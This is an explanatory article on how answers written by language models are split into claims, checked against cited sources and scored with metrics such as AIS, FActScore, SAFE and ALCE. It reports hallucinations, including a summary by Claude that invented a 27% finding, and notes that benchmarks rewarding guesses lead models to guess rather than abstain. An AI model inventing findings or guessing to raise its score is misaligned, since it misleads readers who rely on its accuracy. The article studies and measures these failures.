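# Citing sources and flagging uncertainty in answers written by language models

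## What it means for a generated answer to be supported, correct and certain

Citations and uncertainty flags help readers judge how far they can rely on text written by a language model. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models, as do the summaries that Google shows with its search results. A citation links a statement to a document where the reader can check it, and a flag marks a statement as unsupported or doubtful. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in these summaries lacks support in the sources they cite. That figure depends on what "support" means, which readers can easily confuse with truth.

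### Answering from memory and from documents

A model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the question and the text so far, and the system picks one. If the model receives only the question, the facts in the answer can only come from its parameters, the billions of numbers that developers adjusted during training. Text that recurred in training influenced these numbers, usually without leaving any record of which document it came from, so a model that answers from its parameters alone may have no source to cite.

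The alternative is to fetch documents first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program looks for passages relevant to the question. The system then adds those passages to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model writes its answer piece by piece, as before. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, and 73 of them use methods that retrieve documents before writing. RAG alone does not produce citations. Schreieder and colleagues point out that developers have to add a mechanism that refers the reader back to the retrieved documents.

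RAG also doesn't stop a model from relying on what it learned in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports earlier work in which models judged whether one text implied another. The models sometimes based their judgment on whether the second text had appeared in their training data, not on the first text. A RAG answer can therefore mix sentences based on the documents with sentences based on memory, and the two look alike.

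The wording doesn't show which sentences are sound, either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

A language model can give a wrong date in an otherwise faultless sentence partly because spelling follows patterns and birthdays don't. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, but it can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training text, so any date it gives is arbitrary.

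Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They take a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous statements. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration and is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong ones. A related result for rare facts is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model that has completed only the first stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

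That argument covers only the first stage of training, and it doesn't apply to a model that always writes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say finished products still guess because of the tests that developers optimise for, most of which give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while a blank earns zero. Automated grading adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how models used as graders often miss subtle factual errors and mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

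An expert can be fooled just as easily outside their own subject. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops in Manchester and Bristol. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was not about memory, and the figure does not appear in it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) writes that a number like this "makes a sentence feel checked", and reports noticing the error only through having co-written the paper.

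### The "according to" test

"Hallucination" also commonly means text that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt, a meaning that Kalai and colleagues mention too. This second meaning compares the answer with the material the model had, rather than with the world as the first does. Applying it to a cited source requires an exact test of whether the source supports a statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed such a test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*.

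The test applies to a sentence, *s*, and the parts of a body of documents, *P*, that the system supplies with it. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s". If the system supplies no source, the sentence fails the test, even if it states a well-known fact.

For the test to work, *s* needs a definite meaning. Rashkin and colleagues therefore begin with "standalone propositions", declarative sentences that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is known. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because "ago" is counted from the date of the conversation. Most sentences in a real answer do not qualify, because they depend on the sentences around them.

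Their own example is a conversation about Harrison, the lead guitarist of the Beatles. The source is a short encyclopedia passage that gives the dates of his birth and death, 25 February 1943 and 29 November 2001, and goes on: "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968." Suppose a model receives that passage and writes the following answer, whose last sentence goes beyond the original conversation:

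> George Harrison's first solo album was Wonderwall Music. It came out in November 1968. He was 25 years old. Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay.

The sentence "He was 25 years old" doesn't express a complete proposition on its own, because it leaves out who "he" is and when he was 25. The preceding sentences supply the full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this spelled-out paraphrase an "explicature", a term from linguistics, and apply the test to it instead of the original sentence.

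| Sentence in the answer | Meaning in context | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison's first solo album was Wonderwall Music. | The same | Yes, almost word for word |
| It came out in November 1968. | Wonderwall Music came out in November 1968. | Yes |
| He was 25 years old. | George Harrison was 25 when Wonderwall Music came out. | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay. | George Harrison recorded part of Wonderwall Music in Bombay. | No, it contains nothing about where he recorded |

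The passage doesn't give the age of 25, so a reader has to subtract one date from the other. Rashkin and colleagues accept such reasoning as support, but they admit that inference makes the test harder to apply. One of their examples adds the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is simple, but the evidence doesn't state that these three films make up the trilogy, and not all readers will know that.

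The "generic hearer" is thus an idealisation, and in practice people have to stand in for it. In the paper's human study, five trained annotators judged each output. They first decided whether they could understand it without seeing the source, and only then whether the source supported all of it. Pairs of annotators agreed about support 88 to 92% of the time, depending on the task. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, but two of the researchers tended to be stricter than the annotators when they judged a sample themselves. For instance, the researchers were unsure whether a passage that mentioned only "Mayer" was about John Mayer.

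In the same study, Rashkin and colleagues trained versions of T5, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions in conversation, some with the relevant document in the input and some without. Among the answers that annotators could understand, about 88% passed the test when the model had the document, and only 22 to 25% when it did not. The low figure doesn't measure how many of those answers were false, because an answer from memory can be correct even if the document doesn't support it.

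### Truth, support, faithfulness and confidence

The Bombay sentence, for example, fails the "according to" test, and a careful checker with only the encyclopedia passage could conclude only that it was unsupported. However, *Wonderwall Music* (Hurwitz, 2020), an article on Harrison's official website, describes sessions at the record company EMI's Bombay studio from 9 to 14 January 1968, with others in London before and after. The claim is therefore true, but it lacked a citation to a source that supports it.

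People also make claims that their sources don't support, and such claims aren't necessarily false. One of the human-written reference answers in the study correctly dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, although the passage supplied with the question doesn't give the year. Among news summaries written by journalists, only 54% of those that annotators could understand passed the test for support. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the writers drew on pictures, headlines or their readers' background knowledge.

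A claim can also be supported but false, because the test takes the source as given. If the passage had misprinted Harrison's birth year as 1942, the claim that he was 26 when the album came out would pass the test but be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Claims based on a source with a small error can still be true. Cheat Sheet, an entertainment site, notes that some sources give Harrison's birthday as 24 February, although his birth certificate gives the 25th. He was 25 in November 1968 either way. The release date is more of a problem, because Hurwitz gives 1 November for Britain and 2 December for the United States. The passage fully supports the answer's second sentence, but that sentence is true for only one of the two countries.

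A sentence can be true and supported by its cited source even if the model didn't use that source to write it. *Wonderwall Music* is a well-documented album, so a model might well produce its title and release date from memory without using the passage in its input. A citation to the passage would still be correct, because the passage supports the claim, but it would not be faithful. A faithful citation names a source that supports the claim and also influenced the model's writing of it. Writing first and then citing whatever seems to match is called post-rationalization. (In Rashkin and colleagues' paper, as in many from that period, "faithful" simply describes text that its source supports.) The reader sees the same sentence and citation whether or not the model used the source. The difference is likely to matter when the source corrects something wrong or out of date in the model's memory,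 because a model that ignores the source will repeat the old error.

Influence alone does not make an answer faithful to its source, as another output in the study shows. Given a table of the baseball player Manny Trillo's career statistics, a T5 model credited him with 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. In the table, 1,780 is the number of games he played and 1,562 is his number of hits. A model can also rely on its source and report it accurately but still be wrong because the source is wrong, as it would be if it faithfully cited the misprinted birth year.

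Confidence is a number or phrase for how likely a claim is to be true. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, can only be judged over many claims, whereas we can check whether the Bombay sentence is true, or whether the passage supports it, on its own. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of all the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true and the other 20% are false. A model that gave 60% confidence to a thousand true claims would be badly calibrated even though it made no errors. Overconfidence is the usual problem, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being correct.

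A confidence estimate can refer to whether a claim is true or to whether the cited source supports it. For the Bombay sentence, confidence that the claim is true should be high, given Hurwitz's account, but confidence that the encyclopedia passage supports it should be close to zero. If the sentence is marked only "90%", the reader cannot tell which is meant.

A system that finds a doubtful claim can respond in several ways. It can find and cite a source that supports the claim, as Hurwitz's article does for Bombay. It can keep the claim and flag it, or hedge it with a word such as "probably". It can revise the claim to match the source, or delete it. If too little of the answer would remain, it can decline to answer. Deletion would have removed a true and interesting fact about Harrison's album, but it was the only sensible choice for the 27% in Illingworth's summary.

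## Splitting an answer into claims and labelling each one

A system has to find the claims in an answer before it can cite sources for them, flag them or delete them. One sentence can hold several claims or none, and many sentences only make sense alongside the sentences around them. Checking systems therefore drop text that contains no checkable claim, split the rest into individual claims, and rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization. Mistakes in extracting or rewriting claims carry over into every later step, because the verifier checks the rewritten claim rather than the original sentence.

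### From sentences to claims

Most current systems use a language model with written instructions to split an answer into claims. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) prints its instructions in full. It studies financial agents, which are language models that can search, fetch data and calculate before they answer. Under these instructions, the model must extract every statement that someone could check against the outside world, even if the question didn't call for it. It must leave out forecasts, opinions, recommendations, headings and disclaimers. It splits a conjunction if one half could be right and the other wrong, and keeps qualifiers such as the currency or the reporting period. It also records which characters of the answer each claim came from, so that a later step can attach a citation or a flag to the right words.

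All four sentences of the George Harrison answer assert something checkable, so the system keeps them all. It would have dropped an opening "Good question" or a closing remark that the album is underrated. Each sentence contains just one claim, so the answer yields four: the album's title, its release date, Harrison's age when it came out, and the recording in Bombay. In the conversation that Rashkin and colleagues used, the reply "it was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968" contains two claims, because the title could be right and the date wrong.

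The claim about his age needs the most care. Only replacing "he" with a name would give "George Harrison was 25 years old", which would be useless to check because everyone who lives past 25 was 25 at some point. A source could support that sentence even if it showed that Harrison was 30 when the album appeared.

### FActScore and its successors

The model for most later systems is the method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They split answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit: a sentence by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The score of an answer is

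FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

and the score of a model is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. Checked against the encyclopedia passage, the Harrison answer scores 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A test that requires the source to support everything would simply fail it.

To try the method, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into facts, one group of annotators corrected the split, and another checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the formula.

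Min and colleagues openly state the formula's assumptions. There must be no dispute about whether a source supports a claim, and the source must not contradict itself. Every claim also has equal weight, so the Bombay detail counts as much as the album's title. The formula doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google searches and added a measure of completeness. The user chooses a target number of facts, K. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of recall and the FActScore-style precision. With K set to 10, the Harrison answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.3, which gives 0.43. An answer containing only the album's title would score 0.18, although it would get full marks under FActScore.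 In *TriQua* (2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger object that the choice of K is subjective. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts relevant to the question and can weight those facts by importance.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, and it splits and rewrites in one step, whereas SAFE splits first and rewrites afterwards. Both then check the claims one at a time, which is expensive. SAFE can make 13 calls to a model or search engine for one claim: two to make it self-contained and judge its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. The four Harrison claims could take 52 calls, many of them about the same album.

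*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste. Earlier claim-by-claim systems ran between 35.9 and 103.7 searches per answer, and 23.5 to 66.5% of the links returned were repeats. EAVer, released in September 2026, is a single model trained to handle the whole answer. It lists the claims, gives each a main subject and a confidence level (high, medium or low), and groups the claims that share a subject. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges the group directly. Otherwise it searches, writes a short memo of the evidence and judges every claim in the group from it. On the same test it averaged 3.42 searches per answer, with 0.3% repeated links. The Harrison claims would probably form one group and share a search.

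Grouping doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues switched it off, searches rose from 4.1 to 6.35 per answer on one test set, and a score that averages performance on supported and unsupported claims fell from 74.1 to 71.8. Skipping the search is riskier. When EAVer judges a claim directly, it may label the claim "supported" based on the model's memory alone, without a source. It was right about 85% of the claims it marked as high confidence. The main version still accepted 36 to 42% of unsupported claims, no better than the best earlier system, so most of the gain is in efficiency.

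### What the labels tell a reader

The label "not supported" doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or never mentions the subject. When checked against the encyclopedia passage, the Bombay claim would get the same label as a claim that the album came out in 1975. Larger label sets have a separate label for each case.

AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, gives each claim one of four labels based on its evidence: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2024) reproduce one entry in *FZI-WIM at AVeriTeC Shared Task*. The claim, from August 2020, is that Donald Trump has kept his promises to voters. The label is conflicting evidence because the evidence lists both promises he kept and promises he didn't, and the claim doesn't say that he kept all of them.

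Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) use five labels in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about large companies, extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the official filings the agents had worked from.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The filings support the substance of the claim |
| Partially verified | They support its central statement, but not every figure or detail |
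| Unverified | Someone could check the claim, but the available evidence doesn't settle it |
| Refuted | The filings directly contradict a material part of it |
| Not applicable | The claim is an opinion, a disclaimer or similar |

This scheme keeps opinions and labels them, so a reader can see that nobody checked them. Its weak point is the label "partially verified", which doesn't show which part of a claim lacks support. Between 27 and 42% of claims got this label, depending on the agent.

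Labels on single claims can also make a document look safer than it is. Only 1.2 to 1.8% of the claims were refuted, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If each of *n* claims independently had a probability *p* of being refuted, the chance of at least one in a memo would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 45% for 50 claims and a rate of 1.2%. The formula is only a guide because real errors cluster in some memos, but it shows why a reader of a long answer needs the label on each claim and not just the average.

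AgenticFinBench, released in November 2026, gives each claim two verdicts. The first is whether the claim is "grounded", meaning that the agent's own records support it. Search results, retrieved text and calculations from recorded figures count as records, but the model's own reasoning doesn't. For the second, a verifier with access to outside sources judges whether the claim is true and marks it verified, refuted or unverified. Zhou and colleagues call a claim hallucinated only if it is both ungrounded and refuted. On samples of 2,126 claims for grounding and 1,372 for truth, the automatic verdicts matched those of financial experts about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

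The table below labels the Harrison claims using AVeriTeC's set of labels and AgenticFinBench's. The AgenticFinBench labels apply if the agent's records contain only the encyclopedia passage and the verifier also finds Hurwitz's article from Harrison's official website.

| Claim | AVeriTeC, passage only | AVeriTeC, passage and article | AgenticFinBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solo album was Wonderwall Music | Supported | Supported | Grounded, verified |
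| Came out in November 1968 | Supported | Conflicting evidence | Grounded; verified for Britain, refuted for the United States |
| Harrison was 25 at the time | Supported | Supported | Grounded, verified |
| Recorded partly in Bombay | Not enough evidence | Supported | Ungrounded, verified |

AVeriTeC's label for the Bombay claim changes with the evidence, and "supported" in the third column doesn't show that the system had no source for the claim when it wrote it. The pair "ungrounded, verified" records both the lack of a source and the supporting evidence. Depending on the agent, 43 to 91% of the ungrounded claims in the study turned out to be true, so a system that treated every ungrounded claim as false would raise many false alarms.

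AgenticFinBench handles the release date less well because it has no label for conflicting evidence, so a verifier would have to pick one of its three verdicts. Its summary figures also count a claim as grounded even when it is refuted. If an agent repeats a wrong number from a database, the claim is grounded but false. A "grounded" label doesn't prove that the model used the record when it wrote the sentence.

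### Where splitting goes wrong

The choice of splitter can change a score even when the text stays the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) used seven splitters to score biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1 to 35.3% depending on the splitter, and GPT-4's from 35.6 to 56.1%. Most of that spread comes from one splitter, which splits sentences by grammatical analysis. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 ranked first among the 12 models with every other splitter, but third with this one.

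The other six splitters, which all prompt a language model to write the claims, gave averages between 33.0 and 35.3%. But splitters can get the same score from very different lists of claims. The one that produced the fewest claims, 20 per biography, and the one that produced the most, 44, both averaged 33.0%.

Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This raised the score in 80 of 84 comparisons, which suggests that splitters had been adding errors that weren't in the biographies. With newer models, invented claims appear rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer, but 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. Splitters can also leave things out.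 *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for this by recombining the claims and using an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, to estimate whether they cover the original statement.

Smaller claims make errors easier to locate, but they lose context more easily. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will seem to contradict it. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the whole sentence count as wrong. TriQua stores the population as a core statement, attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, and scores each part. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would get two-thirds of the credit instead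 of none.

When both used the same large model, TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. That is a small gain. Partial credit is also more useful for scoring a model than for deciding what to show a reader, because the wrong year would still mislead them.

**Compound claims.** Luo and colleagues print all 47 claims from one memo about the retailer Home Depot. One claim combines a sentence giving diluted earnings per share of $3.02, against $2.82 a year earlier, with a sentence giving the number of customer transactions. The checker matched two of the three figures and labelled the claim partially verified, although it verified the $3.02 in a separate claim. Another claim, from the memo's conclusion, combines seven statements. The checker verified the figures in five of them elsewhere, but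 it refuted the whole claim because the memo wrongly states that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth. Such cases are probably a minority, since a manual check of 500 claims found that 96% had correct boundaries.

**Trivial and repeated claims.** A splitter that added "George Harrison released an album" and "Wonderwall Music is an album" to the four Harrison claims would raise the score from 75% to 83%, even though the Bombay claim would still be unsupported. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier systems often split too finely. On a test set with human-labelled claims, FActScore's claims scored 31 out of 100 for matching the reference list, against 74 for EAVer's. Repetition can count against an answer. In the Home Depot memo, three claims contain the same figure for sales per square foot, $556.90. Two are refuted and the third, which also contains a growth rate, is partially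 verified, so a single figure results in two errors and an inconsistency. TriQua counts a repeated statement only once.

**Unsupported conclusions.** Suppose the answer had said that Harrison recorded in Bombay in January 1968 and the album came out in November, so the recording took ten months. Hurwitz's article supports both dates, but a release date doesn't show when recording ended. If the splitter extracts only the dates, the sentence counts as fully supported. The splitter has to extract the conclusion as a separate claim, and the verifier has to judge whether it follows.

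Even when the splitter extracts a wrong conclusion, the verifier can miss the error if it checks that conclusion in isolation. The Home Depot memo reports that sales of decor products fell by 0.3%, but its next sentence says that "no listed driver declined year over year". The verifier found related evidence for the second statement and labelled it partially verified. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) identifies, in long answers about cryptocurrency, seven kinds of higher-level error that factual checks don't reliably catch. Zhou and colleagues score the reasoning of each answer separately from its claims. Of the reasoning requirements that agents failed to meet, 46% involved explaining how events affect profits or share prices.

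## Checking whether a source supports a claim

After splitting an answer into claims, a system uses a program called a verifier to check whether a source supports each claim. The verifier is usually either an entailment model or a general language model with written instructions for judging support. Either one takes the reader's place in the "according to" test. Verifiers' results differ so much that the same citations can look several times better or worse depending on which verifier is used.

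### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the first implies the second. To check a citation, the system enters the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Many studies of citations use TRUE, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on six collections of labelled text pairs. TRUE outputs "1" if the passage entails the claim, and the probability of that output serves as the score. With the encyclopedia passage about George Harrison as the premise, "Wonderwall Music came out in November 1968" should score close to 1 and the claim about Bombay close to 0. Like the label "not supported", a low score can mean that the passage either contradicts the claim or omits the information needed to support it.

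Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a score for a whole answer from these probabilities:

attribution score = average over sentences *s* of the highest NLI(*e*, *s*) among the evidence snippets *e*

Here NLI(*e*, *s*) is the probability that snippet *e* entails sentence *s*. The system first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, then scores it against every snippet, keeps its best score and averages the best scores of all the sentences. Suppose the encyclopedia passage is the only snippet and the four Harrison sentences score 0.98, 0.96, 0.70 and 0.02. The answer then scores 0.67. If the system adds Hurwitz's article and the Bombay sentence rises from 0.02 to 0.97, the answer scores 0.90.

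The 0.70 is the score for the sentence about Harrison's age, which the model has to work out from two dates. The passage fully supports that sentence. The score reflects the model's doubt, but the average counts it as 0.70 of a supported sentence. The formula also uses only the best single snippet, so a sentence that needs two snippets can get a low score even if the two together prove it.

### Language models as judges

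A judge model receives an instruction, the claim and the source, and writes its verdict as text. The instruction defines the labels, so a developer can ask for a yes or no, a larger set of labels or a rating from 1 to 5. Many instructions also tell the model to write out its reasoning first. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) compared this approach with training smaller models for the task. GPT-4 did best, with about 85% accuracy on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. But New Bing ran on GPT-4, and according to the paper, using one model both to write and to judge may have skewed the result.

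The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *CiteVerifier*, Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025) gave Command R+ two prompts for the same task. With the first, it accepted 96% of the documents that deserved a citation and rejected 81% of those that didn't. With the second, it accepted 68% and rejected 96%. Stricter wording doesn't always help. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail, and it accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones, so it was not much more accurate overall. Showing it the user's question didn't help either, since it sometimes rejected supported claims because the source didn't answer the question.

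Newer models can judge whether a short source supports a claim about as well as people can. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. The annotators agreed with each other on 91% of the claim-quotation pairs, and the model agreed with one of them on 91% and the other on 89%. Whenever the model disagreed with an annotator, the model's judgment was stricter.

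Other judges are less reliable. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three of them with human annotators and found agreement of 80 to 95%. Grok 4.1 Fast, which agreed least with the annotators, was also lenient and reported fewer unsupported claims in the main study. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), one of two judges agreed very little with two biotechnology students about whether verdicts on biomedical claims were correct, but agreed with them more about safety.

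A judge can also get the totals roughly right while mislabelling individual claims. *LLMpedia* (2026) had a human expert review 99 claims that a judge had divided equally between supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. The expert labelled 37 as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as having insufficient evidence. Agreement was lowest for refuted claims, where the judge has to tell a contradiction from an omission. The supported total changed by only four because many errors cancelled out, but a reader would still see flags on the wrong sentences.

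### Long sources and partial support

If a verifier cuts a long document to fit the model's input, it misses any evidence after the cut. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that keeping only the beginning of a passage inflates the measured share of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead divide each passage into overlapping 600-character windows that start 300 characters apart, and accept the claim if any window supports it. This finds a supporting sentence anywhere in the passage, but it can still miss support for a claim that combines facts from distant parts.

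Another error occurs when each source supports only part of a sentence. In an example from Wojtasik and colleagues, a sentence compares the populations of two Chinese cities, Liuzhou and Liaoyang. One document gives Liuzhou's population and another gives Liaoyang's, so a writer should cite both, but neither proves the comparison by itself. On a set of such answers, TRUE accepted 92% of the properly supported sentences when given all their documents together. When given one document at a time, it accepted only 39% of the documents that deserved a citation.

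One city's population doesn't entail a comparison, so TRUE's low score on single documents isn't a fault in the model. The error comes from assuming that a document doesn't belong in the citation if it doesn't entail the whole sentence. The 92% probably overstates TRUE's performance, because Wojtasik and colleagues had used TRUE to filter the answers before checking them by hand. Even on this filtered set, TRUE accepted about 20% of the cases in which the answer was wrong or a necessary document was missing.

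Splitting the sentence into claims solves only part of the problem. Each document can then support one population figure, but the claim that Liuzhou is larger still needs both documents.

### The ALCE rules for recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark built around TRUE that provides the usual scores for citations. A system answers questions and cites 100-word passages, and ALCE scores each sentence and each citation as 0 or 1.

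Citation recall is the average score of an answer's sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise.

An answer's citation precision is the average score of its citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations together do.

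In symbols, let *C* be the set of passages that sentence *s* cites, and let φ be 1 if the verifier finds entailment and 0 if it doesn't. Citation *c* is irrelevant if

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

Suppose the sentence "George Harrison released his first solo album, Wonderwall Music, in November 1968" cites sources A and B. Source A, the encyclopedia passage, supports the whole sentence, so recall is 1 whatever B contains, provided the verifier makes no mistakes.

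| What source B contains | Does B support the sentence alone? | Does A support it without B? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts as A | Yes | Yes | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| Only the album's title and release date | No | Yes | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Nothing about the album | No | Yes | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

In the first row, B is redundant but not irrelevant, because it supports the whole sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, since writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may want several for something like medical advice. The second and third rows get the same score, even though B confirms the release date in the second and nothing in the third. The benchmark's instructions for human annotators give credit for partial support, so a person following them would accept B in the second row.

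Gao, Yen and colleagues tested the rules by asking paid workers to judge answers from three systems. The automatic scores matched the human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The lower figure partly reflects the problem in the second row. The workers agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's decisions to mark a citation as irrelevant, so a tool that deleted every such citation would remove many useful ones. Gao, Yen and colleagues found no existing model that could detect partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly at it. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that newer judges have largely solved this problem, at least for short quotations.

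ALCE's automatic verifier and the workers agreed more closely on averages than on individual verdicts. For ordinary ChatGPT answers to one set of questions, ALCE measured a recall of 75.3% and the workers 74.7%. When the system wrote four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall, the gap widened to 83.9% against the workers' 79.3%. Selecting the answers a verifier scores highest also favors answers it overrates, so the same verifier shouldn't be used to grade the result.

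Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, object that ALCE can penalize duplicate sources. Suppose that A confirms only that the album was Harrison's first, while B and a third source, C, confirm only the title and date. The sentence needs A and either B or C. ALCE marks both B and C as irrelevant, because removing either one leaves the sentence supported, and precision falls to one third. Qian and colleagues count a citation if it supports the sentence alone, or if some group of the other citations supports the sentence only when that citation is added, so all three count. On one set of questions, this change raised GPT-3.5's precision from 24.9% to 47.2% for the same answers.

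They also change recall by leaving out any sentence that has no citation and that none of the retrieved documents support. This excludes phrases such as "Next, I will answer the question", but it would also exclude an invented fact that the model didn't cite.

### Support is only part of a good citation

Checking a claim against only the cited source doesn't show whether a better source was available. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation of inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. ALCE would give this citation full marks because the script supports the explanation, but a physics book would be a more credible source.

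CiteEval-Auto gives a judge model the question, the whole answer and every retrieved document. The judge first classifies each sentence by its source: the documents, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer or the answering model's memory. It rates only the sentences that draw on the documents. For these, it lists edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding missing evidence, then gives a rating from 1 to 5. The final version combines this rating with a second one calculated from the edits.

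On 1,000 answers, CiteEval-Auto's scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for ALCE's recall. This comparison favours CiteEval-Auto because the human raters followed the same guidelines as its judge, and because it used GPT-4o while ALCE used the much older TRUE. A method closer to ALCE's recall that used GPT-4o as the verifier reached 0.61, so the stronger model may account for much of the improvement. CiteEval doesn't rate sentences that come only from the model's memory, so, like Qian and colleagues' recall, it needs a separate count of uncited claims.

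### Five verifiers on the same citations

Goo and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier changes the share of citations found to be unsupported. They ran four open models in two published systems for reviewing scientific literature, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a simple setup without retrieval, then checked the citations with five verifiers. The unsupported share ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The type of system accounts for part of that range, since the lowest figure comes from the setup without retrieval. But on the same outputs, the strictest verifier gave a rate three to six times that of the most lenient.

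They also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels. Recall here is the share of supported claims the verifier accepts, which differs from ALCE's citation recall. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

| Verifier | Type | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | Small model trained to check attribution | 0.90 | 0.54 |
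| OpenScholar's checker | Judge that checks citations after writing | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | General language model as judge | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | Automatic scoring toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | Entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

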